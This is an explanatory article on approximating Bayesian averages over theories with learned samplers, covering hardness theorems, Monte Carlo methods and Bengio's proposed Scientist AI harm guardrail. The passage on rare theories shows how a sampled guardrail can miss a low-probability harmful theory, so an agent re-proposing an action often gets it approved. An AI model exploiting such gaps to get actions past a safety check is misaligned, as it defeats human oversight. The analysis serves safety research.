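# Approximating Bayesian averages over theories with learned samplers

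## Averaging over theories and why the sum cannot be computed

Bayesian model averaging predicts using every theory that can explain a set of data, instead of picking one. It takes a weighted mean of the theories' predictions, giving the most weight to theories that were plausible beforehand and fit the data well. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, traces the use of this idea for uncertainty about a model's whole structure to a research agenda that statisticians drew up in 1987 and worked on through the 1990s.

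Most interesting collections of theories are too large to sum over one theory at a time, and for the richest collection, the set of all computer programs, no algorithm can compute the sum. An alternative is to train a neural network, called a learned sampler, that outputs single theories, each about as often as its plausibility warrants, and then to average over a modest number of those outputs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and several colleagues have proposed building safer AI systems on learned samplers. They reason that a system that judges whether an action is dangerous should consider every plausible theory under which the action does harm, including the less likely ones.

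### Theories, priors and posteriors

A theory (τ in the formulas below) is a candidate explanation that assigns a probability to every possible observation. It can be as small as one number, such as the chance that a coin lands heads, or as large as a program that simulates a climate. Many authors call it a "hypothesis" or "model".

Every theory starts with a prior probability, P(τ), which is its plausibility before anyone looks at the data. A common choice gives simpler theories a higher prior. The likelihood, P(D|τ), is the probability that the theory assigns to the data D that actually came in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the theory once the data are in:

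P(τ|D) = P(τ) P(D|τ) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the normalising constant. It is the same product of prior and likelihood, added up over every theory there is:

P(D) = Σ P(τ) P(D|τ)

Dividing by this number makes the posteriors add up to one. Since it is the same for every theory, statisticians often leave it out and write the rule as a proportionality, P(τ|D) ∝ P(τ) P(D|τ). When theories vary continuously, as the bias of a coin does, the sum becomes an integral.

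To predict an outcome y in circumstances x, a Bayesian asks each theory's formula for the probability of y and averages the answers by posterior weight. The result is the posterior predictive:

P(y|x,D) = Σ P(τ|D) P(y|x,τ)

Both sums marginalise over theories, which means they add up the contributions of all theories, each with its weight, so that the answer doesn't depend on any single one. Deleu states that the formula for the posterior predictive requires the old data to hold no further information about the new outcome once the theory is given. A theory that fixes all the relevant probabilities meets this condition, but a diagram showing only what causes what does not, because the old data also hold information about how strong each cause is.

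With enough data, averaging can become unnecessary. If the true theory is among the candidates and the observations are independent draws from it, the posterior typically concentrates on that theory, and the average reduces to its prediction. But Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a 2024 blog post, that even infinite passive observations can leave several causal theories consistent with the data. For example, the chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z imply the same pattern of statistical dependence, so observing the variables cannot distinguish them. Changing Y would affect X in the fork but not in the chain, so someone who is deciding whether to change Y and is worried about X needs both theories in the average.

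### Three theories and one risky action

Suppose only three theories, A, B and C, could explain some data, and an AI system has to judge a proposed action. Under each theory, the action has a harm probability, which is the chance that it leads to an outcome people have designated as harmful.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
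| A | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.0360 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.009 | 0.0036 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0400 | 1.00 | |

The likelihoods need not add up to anything in particular, since each comes from a different theory. The products of prior and likelihood add up to the normalising constant, 0.040, and dividing each product by it gives the posteriors 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then

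0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0090 = 0.0117

Theory A, by far the most probable, puts the risk at 0.001, nearly twelve times lower than the average. This gap matters for a guardrail, a check that rejects a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail that relied on A alone would allow the action, while one that used the average would reject it.

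More than three quarters of the average comes from C, which has a posterior of one in a hundred. Dropping C and rescaling the other two would give about 0.0027. Keeping only the most probable terms in the sum is therefore risky, at least when the quantity of interest is a rare and large harm.

The prior, the likelihood and their product each depend on one theory at a time, so a reader can compute the table's 0.0360 for A without knowing about B or C. Comparing two theories is almost as easy, because the normalising constant cancels from the ratio. A is ten times as probable as B (0.0360 against 0.0036). The data contribute a factor of eight (0.072 against 0.009, a ratio called the Bayes factor), and the priors contribute the remaining 1.25. Bayesian averaging is difficult because it needs the posteriors themselves, and computing even A's posterior of 0.90 requires the normalising constant,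 which is the sum of the products over every theory.

### How fast the number of theories grows

Causal diagrams show how quickly the number of theories in the sum grows. Their standard mathematical form is the directed acyclic graph, which has one point per variable and arrows that never form a loop. Three variables make three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 27 possible graphs. Two of these are loops, leaving 25 acyclic graphs.

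*A003024 as a simple table*, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists 543 possible graphs for four variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years for ten variables. For fifteen variables, there are about 2.4 × 10⁴¹ graphs, and the same computer would need 7.5 × 10²⁴ years. Biologists who study the genes active in a single cell would consider fifteen variables a small problem.

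Restricting the theories helps less than one might hope. A modeller could limit each variable to three direct causes, which is often reasonable. The count for ten variables then falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁶, according to a separate OEIS (2026) entry for graphs with this limit. The billion-a-second machine would need a year instead of 130 years, and each further variable would multiply that time by several hundred or more.

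A graph is also not yet a full theory. It gives the pattern of causes and leaves open how strong they are, so each graph stands for a continuum of theories with different strengths. The likelihood of a graph is itself an average over that continuum:

P(D|G) = ∫ P(D|θ,G) P(θ|G) dθ

Here G is the graph and θ is the list of strengths. Each of the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ terms for ten variables therefore contains an integral that may have no exact solution.

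Large numbers do not settle the question, though. Some sums with astronomically many terms are easy. The graph counts are an example, since nobody obtained them by drawing graphs. MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives the short recurrence behind them:

aₙ = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ C(n,k) 2^(k(n−k)) aₙ₋ₖ, for k from 1 to n, with a₀ = 1

The symbol C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. To count the graphs, we choose k variables to have no causes, let each of them point or not point at each of the other n − k, and arrange the rest in any acyclic way. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables, the terms are 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. A few dozen such operations are enough to count a quintillion graphs. A formula can sometimes add up posterior weights too, if they have an equally convenient pattern. The stronger reason for pessimism is a set of theorems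 from the 1990s showing that a general-purpose formula of this kind is unlikely to exist.

### Why no general shortcut is likely

The theorems concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a table for each variable, which lists the probability of the variable's values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, which requires a sum over the unobserved variables. If one of the unobserved variables is which theory is true, the resulting probability is a posterior predictive. A method that could average over theories quickly in every case would have to do this kind of inference quickly.

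In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check (summarized in Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

Cooper's argument encodes a logic puzzle, known as satisfiability, in a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters in a formula, such as "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", makes the whole formula true. Each choice is a theory, so three letters give eight theories, each with prior 1/8. The data are the single observation that the formula came out true. A theory's likelihood is 1 if its choice satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the normalising constant is the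 fraction of choices that work, which here is four of eight, or 0.5. With 300 letters there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ theories. The network stays small, with one little table per clause and a chain of "and" steps, but computing its normalising constant solves the puzzle, because the constant is above zero exactly when a solution exists.

Computing the sum exactly also counts the solutions. Computer scientists call this class of counting problems #P, and they believe it is much harder than the class of puzzles whose answers can be checked quickly. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993), a conference paper that appeared in full in 1996, built on this connection. It showed that counting is intractable even for very simple formulas, such as Horn formulas, which consist of rules like "if a and b, then c". Ordinary deduction is much easier, since an algorithm can decide whether a Horn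 formula has any solution in time proportional to the formula's length. In Bayesian terms, adding up all the theories that fit the data can be intractable even when finding one of them is fast.

An approximate answer would do for most purposes, so the next result was the more discouraging one. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer is NP-hard as well. They considered two standards of accuracy. If p is the true probability and V the estimate, an absolute approximation with error ε satisfies

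p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε

and a relative approximation satisfies

p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε)

The difference between absolute and relative error matters for small risks. In the three-theory example, p is 0.0117. An absolute error of 0.01 allows any answer from 0.0017 to 0.0217, a range that contains most thresholds one might care about. A relative error of 0.1 limits the answer to between 0.0106 and 0.0129.

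The relative standard is hard to meet because a relative approximation is zero exactly when the true value is zero, so anyone who obtained one for the formula network would know whether the puzzle has a solution. An absolute approximation with an error of 0.01 need not reveal this, because it may not distinguish zero from one part in 10⁹⁰. But once we condition on data, the absolute standard is hard to meet too. Suppose a method could estimate, with an error below one half, the probability that the first letter is true given that the formula is true. An estimate of one half or more means that the real probability is above zero, so if the puzzle has solutions, at least one has the first letter true. A lower estimate means that at least one has it false. We can fix the letter to that value and repeat the process for each remaining letter. If the final choice of values does not satisfy the formula,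 no choice does.

Dagum and Luby's result also covers randomised algorithms. None can meet either standard with high probability in a reasonable time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which complexity theorists do not expect. Averaging over randomly drawn theories is a randomised method, so the result applies to it in general.

These results describe the worst case, so some families of problems can still be easy. Dagum and Luby themselves found one. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), they tied the hardness to networks with extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without them, they gave a randomised algorithm that achieves a good relative approximation in polynomial time. As Huggins explains the condition, the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's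 value can have as its direct causes change must stay below a limit that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The formula network breaks this condition completely, because a clause is true with probability 1 or 0 depending on its letters. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty. This is a problem for averaging over scientific theories, since many of them contain laws and logical rules that hold with near certainty.

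### Summing over all programs

So far the list of theories has been finite, or at least easy to describe. Bengio suggests a more ambitious list, which represents theories as programs so that it includes every computable one, and gives a theory whose description is L bits long a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra bit halves the prior, so the prior favors simple explanations. Such a broad list is attractive because it would include the correct theory, or the best one that a human could conceive.

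Ray Solomonoff worked out the ideal form of this average in the 1960s. For a string of observations x, Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, where a program p of length |p| bits has weight 2^(−|p|). The probability that y comes next is the ratio M(xy)/M(x). No algorithm can compute either quantity to a guaranteed accuracy, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet printed x will ever do so (the halting problem).

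*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an algorithm that approximates M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a little of each at a time, and adds a program's weight to the total whenever that program finishes printing x. The total never falls and it converges to M(x), but nobody can know at any stage how much weight is still to be added.

Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself, because they are ratios of two such totals. Suppose that after a week the programs that have printed x have a total weight of 0.0100, and those that went on to print y have a total weight of 0.0060. The estimate for y is then 0.60. The next week, a ten-bit program with a weight of about 0.001 finishes printing x and continues with something else, so the estimate drops to 0.55. Another program could push it back up. The estimates eventually converge, which makes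 the prediction limit computable, but they don't approach the answer steadily from below or from above, so no estimate is guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) reports this result for the conditional form of Solomonoff's prior.

Some programs print a few symbols and then stall, which makes the weights of the possible continuations add up to less than one. Rescaling the weights fixes this and keeps the result limit computable. Excluding the stalled programs is arguably cleaner, but the resulting mixture is not limit computable for at least some choices of the underlying machine. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Anything above it requires an oracle for the halting problem.

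Capping program length and running time makes the sum computable, but the number of terms is again a problem. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen characters of plain text.

### Where exact averaging works

In a few settings the full sum has a shortcut. The oldest is the conjugate family, a pairing of prior and likelihood in which the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so updating means changing a couple of numbers. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After seven heads and three tails, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss is 8/(8 + 4), or about 0.667, which is the exact average over uncountably many theories. The single best-fitting theory, a bias of 0.7, gives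 a probability of 0.7 instead. Deleu calls conjugacy a notable but rare exception. It does help with causal graphs, where suitable conjugate priors allow the integral over strengths to be computed exactly, leaving one number per graph.

The sum over the graphs themselves yields to dynamic programming, a technique that stores the answers to small subproblems and reuses them. Koivisto and Sood (2004), in *Exact Bayesian Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks*, found an algorithm that computes the exact posterior probability of a feature such as "X is a direct cause of Y", summed over all graphs in which each variable has at most k direct causes. Its running time is of the order

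n 2ⁿ + nᵏ⁺¹ C(m)

where n is the number of variables and C(m) is the cost of scoring one variable against one set of direct causes on m data points.

The saving comes from putting the variables in order. Suppose that causes always come earlier in the order than their effects. Then no loop can arise, and each variable can choose its direct causes from the earlier ones without regard to what the others choose. A graph's score is a product of one factor per variable, so the sum over all graphs that fit the order breaks up into a product of small sums. That leaves the orders, of which there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1. To handle them, note that the contribution of a variable depends on which variables precede it and not on how those are arranged. Let f(S) be the total for all orders of a subset S of the variables, and let g(i, T) be the small sum for variable i when it may choose causes from the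 set T. Then

f(S) = Σ g(i, S without i) × f(S without i), for each i in S

with f equal to 1 for the empty set. The algorithm works upward from small subsets to the full set, of which there are 2ⁿ in all. For fifteen variables and at most three direct causes, n 2ⁿ is 491,520. The number of graphs in the sum is about 2.6 × 10³².

Koivisto and Sood tried the method on synthetic data sets with 17, 22, 37 and 100 variables, and noted that exact computation stays feasible for large numbers of variables if the graphs are suitably restricted in advance. In a 2006 follow-up, *Advances in Exact Bayesian Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks*, Koivisto obtained the probabilities of all n(n − 1) possible arrows in about the time the first algorithm took for one. Without restrictions, the practical limit is somewhere in the twenties of variables or slightly more. The term n 2ⁿ is 21 million at twenty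 variables, 4.4 × 10¹³ at forty and 6.9 × 10¹⁹ at sixty.

The shortcut also gives extra prior weight to graphs that fit many orders, because the sum runs over orders and counts a graph once for each order it fits. The chain X → Y → Z fits one order, while the fork X ← Y → Z fits two (Y, X, Z and Y, Z, X), so the fork starts with twice the chain's prior. Passive observation cannot correct this preference, because the two graphs imply the same statistical dependences. In *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks*, Tian and He (2009) call this a main drawback of the approach. The shortcut also works only for questions that, like the score, break up variable by variable, because otherwise the sums do not separate. It can compute the probability that one arrow is present, but generally not the probability that an action leads to harm through some long path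 of causes.

### The proposal to sample instead of summing

Networks that sample theories existed before anyone proposed them as a basis for safe AI. In 2022 Deleu, Bengio and others trained a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to produce causal graphs in proportion to their posterior probability. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. The score can be the product of prior and likelihood, which can be computed separately for each theory, as in the three-theory table, so training does not require the normalising constant. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, presented such networks as a form of amortised inference, in which most of the computation happens during training and each later answer requires little. They were interested in drugs, materials and the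 design of experiments.

Bengio made the connection to safety in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*. Exact Bayesian calculation is intractable, but he argued that large neural networks could approximate it very well. A network does not need to list all the theories, only to generate them one at a time with the right frequencies. Bengio imagined one network that generates theories and another that learns from it to answer questions, including how likely an action is to cause major harm. A system could then reject any action for which that probability exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by humans. He objected that existing training methods may implicitly settle on one of the many theories that fit the data, as a guardrail that relied on theory A would.

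The 2024 post added the prior over programs and a plan for bounding the risk of harm. It also argued that learning should help where summation fails, because the theories in a realistic problem share regularities and a trained network can generalise from the theories it was trained on to exponentially many others. The proposal relies heavily on this argument, because the hardness theorems apply to samplers too. In the satisfiability example, drawing one theory from the posterior means finding a solution to the puzzle, so no sampler of moderate size can be expected to work on every problem. Bengio's 2023 post says that larger networks with longer training are guaranteed to converge to the Bayesian answer, but a guarantee about the limit does not bound the computation needed for a given accuracy. However, Huggins points to distributions that are easy to sample even though, under standard assumptions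 in complexity theory, their probabilities are hard to compute. Sampling can therefore be easier than computing probabilities, but whether it is easy enough depends on the theories and the data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest early statement of the programme. It describes a proposed system called Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues intend it as a research tool and as a guardrail for other developers' AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes. The plan relies on a training objective with a single optimal solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and they expect a network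 to get closer to that solution with more computing power.

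## Replacing the sum with sampled theories

Averaging the predictions of theories sampled from the posterior can approximate the full Bayesian average. The accuracy depends on how many theories are sampled and how much their predictions vary, not on how many theories exist. But a modest sample can miss the one theory that predicts harm, and sampling from the posterior is itself hard.

### One theory, then one outcome

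The method rests on an identity. Draw one theory τ from the posterior P(τ|D), then draw an outcome y from the probabilities P(y|x,τ) that this theory assigns. The chance of getting that theory and that outcome together is P(τ|D) P(y|x,τ). Any theory could have led to y, so the chance of getting y at all is

Σ P(τ|D) P(y|x,τ) = P(y|x,D)

which is the posterior predictive. The outcome is an exact draw from the average over all theories, even though the procedure used only one of them.

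In the three-theory example, 10,000 repetitions would draw A about 9,000 times, and 9 of those would end in harm. About 900 would draw B, with 18 harms, and about 100 would draw C, with 90. The total is 117 in 10,000, or 0.0117, the same as the exact sum.

Both random draws are necessary. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, explains that the first accounts for uncertainty about which theory is true (epistemic uncertainty) and the second for the randomness that remains under a known theory (aleatoric uncertainty). If we skipped the second draw and took each theory's most likely outcome, we would count harm only under C and get 0.010. The chapter also says that new predictions require only the saved draws, not the original data, so one batch can be reused for many questions.

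If a question involves several outcomes, they must all come from the same drawn theory. Suppose the system would take the risky action ten times, with independent outcomes given the theory. The probability of at least one harm is about 0.010 under A, 0.183 under B and almost 1 under C. Weighting these by the probabilities of the theories gives 0.035, whereas drawing a fresh theory for each occasion would give 0.111. Fresh draws would also give a probability of 0.00014 for harm on both of two given occasions. The correct figure is 0.0081, which is higher because harm is likely on every occasion if C is true.

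### The error of an average over N theories

To estimate a probability, it is more efficient to average the theories' own predictions than to draw outcomes and count them. With N drawn theories τ₁ to τ_N, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ P(y|x,τᵢ), for i from 1 to N

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its mean over all possible batches is the true value. For independent draws, its standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the theories' predictions under the posterior. In the example,

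σ² = 0.90 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 0.9² − 0.0117² ≈ 0.0080

so σ is about 0.089, and 100 draws give a standard error of about 0.009. Counting harmful outcomes instead would raise σ to about 0.108, and would take some 45% more draws for the same accuracy.

The number of theories does not appear in the formula, so with the same spread of predictions, 100 draws are as accurate for the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs on ten variables as for three theories. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, σ cannot exceed 0.5, and 10,000 independent draws give a standard error of at most 0.005. Anyone who can draw from the posterior can therefore approximate the average with a small absolute error and little computation.

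A good relative approximation takes more draws. An estimate with an error of 0.009 is not much use when the true value is 0.0117. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value takes about 5,800 draws, and each further halving takes four times as many.

### Rare theories and severe outcomes

The standard error also hides how the estimates are distributed. Almost all the spread in the example comes from C, so the estimate depends on how many times C happens to turn up among the 100 draws:

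| Draws of C | Share of batches | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0117 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0207 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.030 or higher |

The estimates are right on average, but more than a third of batches give an estimate below a quarter of the true risk. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action in those cases. If it drew a new batch each time an agent proposed the action, at least one of five proposals would pass about 90% of the time.

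An analyst cannot detect the problem from a batch without C. Analysts usually estimate σ from the draws, and these draws contain only A and B, which nearly agree. The analyst would report a risk of 0.0027 with a standard error of about 0.0005 and see no reason to draw more.

For a theory with posterior w, the chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − w)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−wN). Reducing this chance to 1% takes 459 draws for C, and about 4.6 million for a theory with a posterior of one in a million. If nearly all the risk came from that rarer theory, estimating the risk to within 10% would take about 100 million draws. Such rare theories can matter a great deal if the outcome is severe enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster a million times worse than an ordinary accident has the same expected harm as one certain accident, yet 99.9% of batches of a thousand draws would miss it.

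### Acting on a single draw

One draw is a poor estimate of risk, but it can be a good basis for exploration, which is how Thompson sampling uses it. As *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the method, the agent draws one theory of its environment from the posterior, finds the best plan assuming that theory is true, and takes the plan's next action. It then updates the posterior on what happened and draws again.

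Suppose a gambler with two slot machines thinks there is a 20% chance that the second pays better. Under Thompson sampling, the gambler plays the second machine 20% of the time. A gambler who always played the machine with the higher average so far might abandon the better one after an unlucky start. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the method succeeds because it keeps trying every action that could plausibly be the best and shifts away from actions that are very unlikely to be. It also takes little compute, since the agent plans for one theory at a time.

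In some tasks, the agent must take several steps in the same direction before it learns anything. For example, if a corridor has a reward at one unknown end, an agent that drew a new theory at every step could keep turning round. A variant called PSRL therefore keeps each sampled theory for several steps or a whole episode.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) extends the guarantees for Thompson sampling from slot machines to any countable class of environments. In the long run, the agent's expected performance approaches the best that is possible from wherever it has ended up. But this guarantee is weak if the agent can fall into a trap, a situation with no way out. Every action in a trap is equally bad, so every action counts as optimal and the guarantee still holds. Worse, an agent with such a guarantee has to explore the traps, because one of them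 might hide a large reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the agent can recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses to them grows more slowly than time. No agent can achieve such slow growth in lost reward in every environment.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) observes that a Thompson sampling agent tries clearly inferior policies less and less often. That helps when mistakes are small, but one early trial is enough to make an irreversible mistake. In the running example, an agent that acted whenever its sampled theory put the risk below 0.01 would act whenever it drew A, which is 90% of the time. If C were true, acting would probably cause harm. The agent would then learn that C is likely, but this would help only if it could still change course.

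Little theory covers agents whose mistakes are permanent. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the most common approach is to let the agent ask for help. Bayesian inference over models of the world is also popular, but it requires a prior that contains the true model, or something close to it, and a posterior that one can at least approximate.

When every candidate theory is wrong, acting on single draws can also distort the evidence. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses cases where rival theories recommend different actions. If each theory fits the data that its own recommended action produces, the posterior settles on one of them, and which one depends on chance early events. If each theory fits badly when the agent follows it, the posterior never settles.

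### Classical ways to obtain draws

All of this assumes that draws from the posterior are available. Several statistical methods can produce them from the product of prior and likelihood, without knowing the normalising constant.

**Importance sampling** draws theories from some easier distribution q(τ), called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

w(τ) = P(τ) P(D|τ) / q(τ)

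The estimate is the weighted mean of the predictions, and the mean weight estimates the normalising constant. If the proposal is the prior, the weights are the likelihoods. In the running example, taking 100 draws from the prior instead of the posterior lowers the standard error from 0.009 to about 0.003, because C has a prior of 0.1 and so appears about ten times. A proposal can therefore deliberately favour theories that predict harm, as long as the weights correct for it.

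With a rich set of theories, however, almost every draw from the prior fits the data so badly that its weight is close to zero. *Scaling and Monte Carlo integration methods* (Cook, 2018) illustrates this with darts thrown at a box that encloses a ball. About one dart in 400 lands inside the ball in ten dimensions, and about one in 10⁷⁰ in 100 dimensions. The usual remedy is to concentrate the proposal around theories already known to fit, but this fails if other plausible theories lie far away. Suppose a proposal built around A and B produces C only once in 10,000 draws. Each C would correctly get about 100 times the weight of an A, but 99% of batches of 100 draws would contain no C. The weights in those batches would be nearly equal, which analysts normally take as a good sign.

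**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) produces draws by moving from theory to theory. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small random change, such as adding or removing one arrow in a causal graph. Under the most common rule, with proposals equally likely in both directions, it always accepts a change that raises the product of prior and likelihood. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio. If theory A has a posterior probability of 0.90 and theory B has 0.09, the algorithm accepts every proposed move from B to A and one in ten from A to B. Since 0.09 × 1 = 0.90 × 0.1, moves in the two directions balance when the algorithm visits each theory in proportion to its posterior.

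*Sampling and counting*, a textbook chapter, gives the theorem behind this. If the walk can get from any theory to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle, it converges to a single distribution, and any distribution that balances every pair of moves must be that one. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. Suppose C differs from A by six arrows, and each of the first three changes cuts the product by a factor of 100. The graph at the midpoint is then a million times less probable than A, so the walk needs about a million steps to reach it, and even then it may turn back. If C and A differed by twelve arrows, with the same factor for each change up to the midpoint, the walk would need about 10¹² steps to get there. Jain and colleagues write that, in general, when the plausible regions are small and well separated, the time to move between them tends to grow exponentially,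 especially in high dimensions.

A standard example from physics is the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that tend to align with their neighbours. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a set of university course notes, points out that updating one spin takes the same time on a grid of any size, but how fast the walk converges depends heavily on the grid's size and the strength of the alignment. When alignment is strong, nearly all the probability belongs to grids that are mostly up or mostly down. A walk that changes one spin at a time can move between these two groups only by passing through improbable mixtures. If it gets stuck in one group, its averages are steady, so it can look as if it has converged.

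Jain and colleagues seem to overstate the limits of MCMC when they say that improved versions of it work only for certain classes of distributions, and not for objects such as graphs. Parallel tempering, one of these improved methods, can be used on graphs. It runs several walks on flattened versions of the posterior and swaps their positions, but it needs the flattened versions to connect the separate regions, which they do not always do.

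**Sequential Monte Carlo** keeps a population of theories and adds the data in portions. After each portion, the algorithm weights every theory by how well it predicted the new data, copies the theories with large weights, drops many of those with small weights, and may then apply a few MCMC steps. The first theories are drawn from the prior, so every region has a chance of being included, but a region can lose all its theories early. Suppose the first half of the data cut C's posterior to 0.001, and the second half would restore it to 0.01. By the halfway point, about nine in ten populations of 100 theories would have no copies of C. C could then return only if an MCMC step happened to reach it from a surviving theory, which again requires crossing between distant regions.

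### Sampling is as hard as approximate counting

A better general-purpose sampler is unlikely to avoid these failures, because efficient sampling is tied to efficient counting. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) proved in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* that, for a broad class of problems, an efficient approximate sampler exists if and only if an efficient approximate counter exists.

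The counter must estimate the number of solutions to within a chosen relative error ε, with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. The sampler must produce solutions from a distribution within a total variation distance δ of uniform, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/δ). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the running example, a sampler that never produced C would be only 0.01 from the posterior, so a small distance does not rule out a missed theory. However, a sampler that meets the definition can make δ much smaller with little extra computation, because its running time is polynomial in log(1/δ).

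The class consists of self-reducible problems, in which fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Satisfiability is one. The formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" from the previous section has four solutions, and a sampler can recover that number without listing them. Half the sampled solutions have a true. Fix a as true and sample again, and half of the remaining solutions have b true. Fix b as true too, and all that remain have c true, which leaves a single solution. The count is therefore

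1 / (1/2 × 1/2 × 1) = 4

Each fraction is easy to estimate because it is never small. When a letter has two possible values, one of them appears in at least half the solutions, and the method can always fix the letter to that value.

*Sampling and counting* bounds the number of samples needed to estimate how many matchings a graph has. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. Removing the edges one at a time gives a chain of smaller graphs. At least half the matchings remain after each removal, because each matching that uses the removed edge can be paired with the same matching without that edge. For m edges and a tolerance of ε, 75m²/ε² samples are enough. For a graph with 100 edges and a tolerance of 10%, 75 million would be enough, however many matchings there are.

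In the reverse direction, a procedure builds a random solution from counts. If two of the four solutions have a true, it sets a to true with probability 2/4, then counts again to choose b, and so on. Approximate counts introduce small errors that multiply over the steps. *Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) corrects them by discarding some finished solutions at random, and more of those that the procedure produces too often. Vigoda also notes that exact counting gives exact sampling, but even an exact sampler yields only an approximate count. This is consistent with the distributions Huggins described, which are easy to sample although their exact probabilities are hard to compute.

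The equivalence between counting and sampling also holds for posteriors, where the number to estimate is a sum of weights, the normalising constant, instead of a count of solutions. *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) describes the result as a way to turn fast sampling into an estimate of this constant. The result applies to causal graphs if the problem can specify in advance that some arrows are present or absent. *Generating graphs randomly* (2022) reports that a similar device, a short list of forbidden edges, allows graphs with prescribed numbers of connections to be treated as self-reducible.

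The hardness of approximate sums therefore also limits samplers, even when theories that fit the data are easy to find. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) covers self-reducible problems where it is easy to tell whether a solution exists, as with the Horn formulas that Roth studied. A randomised algorithm can estimate the count, as a fraction of an exponentially large total, to within an absolute error ε in time proportional to 1/ε². But a fast method that achieved any fixed relative accuracy on the whole class would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable by a randomised algorithm. A fast and accurate sampler would do the same, because of the equivalence between approximate counting and sampling.

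A learned sampler is subject to the same limit, so any advantage it has must come from regularities among the theories. Jain and colleagues give the example of a search that has found three peaks at the corners of a grid. A network trained on the search so far could predict a fourth peak at the remaining corner, whereas MCMC does not use the pattern and would have to cross the low ground between peaks. The network must still find enough peaks to learn the pattern. In the workshop talk *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio says that GFlowNets do not have MCMC's trouble moving between separate regions, but that their training must include exploration to discover those regions. If the peaks had no pattern, as may be the case for the solutions of a hard satisfiability puzzle, finding three would not help the network find the fourth.

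## Training a neural network to sample theories

Most generative networks learn from examples of what they should produce. For a posterior there are no such examples, because drawing them is the problem. A GFlowNet learns instead to match a score, here the product of prior and likelihood, which the literature calls the reward:

R(τ) = P(τ) P(D|τ)

Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) point out in an online tutorial that a trained sampler's quality depends on how many theories one can score, not on the size of a training set. They see underfitting, rather than overfitting, as the main risk.

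### One equation per theory

Suppose for a moment that the network could list a probability q(τ) for every theory, along with one extra number, Z. Training tries to make the following equation true for each theory:

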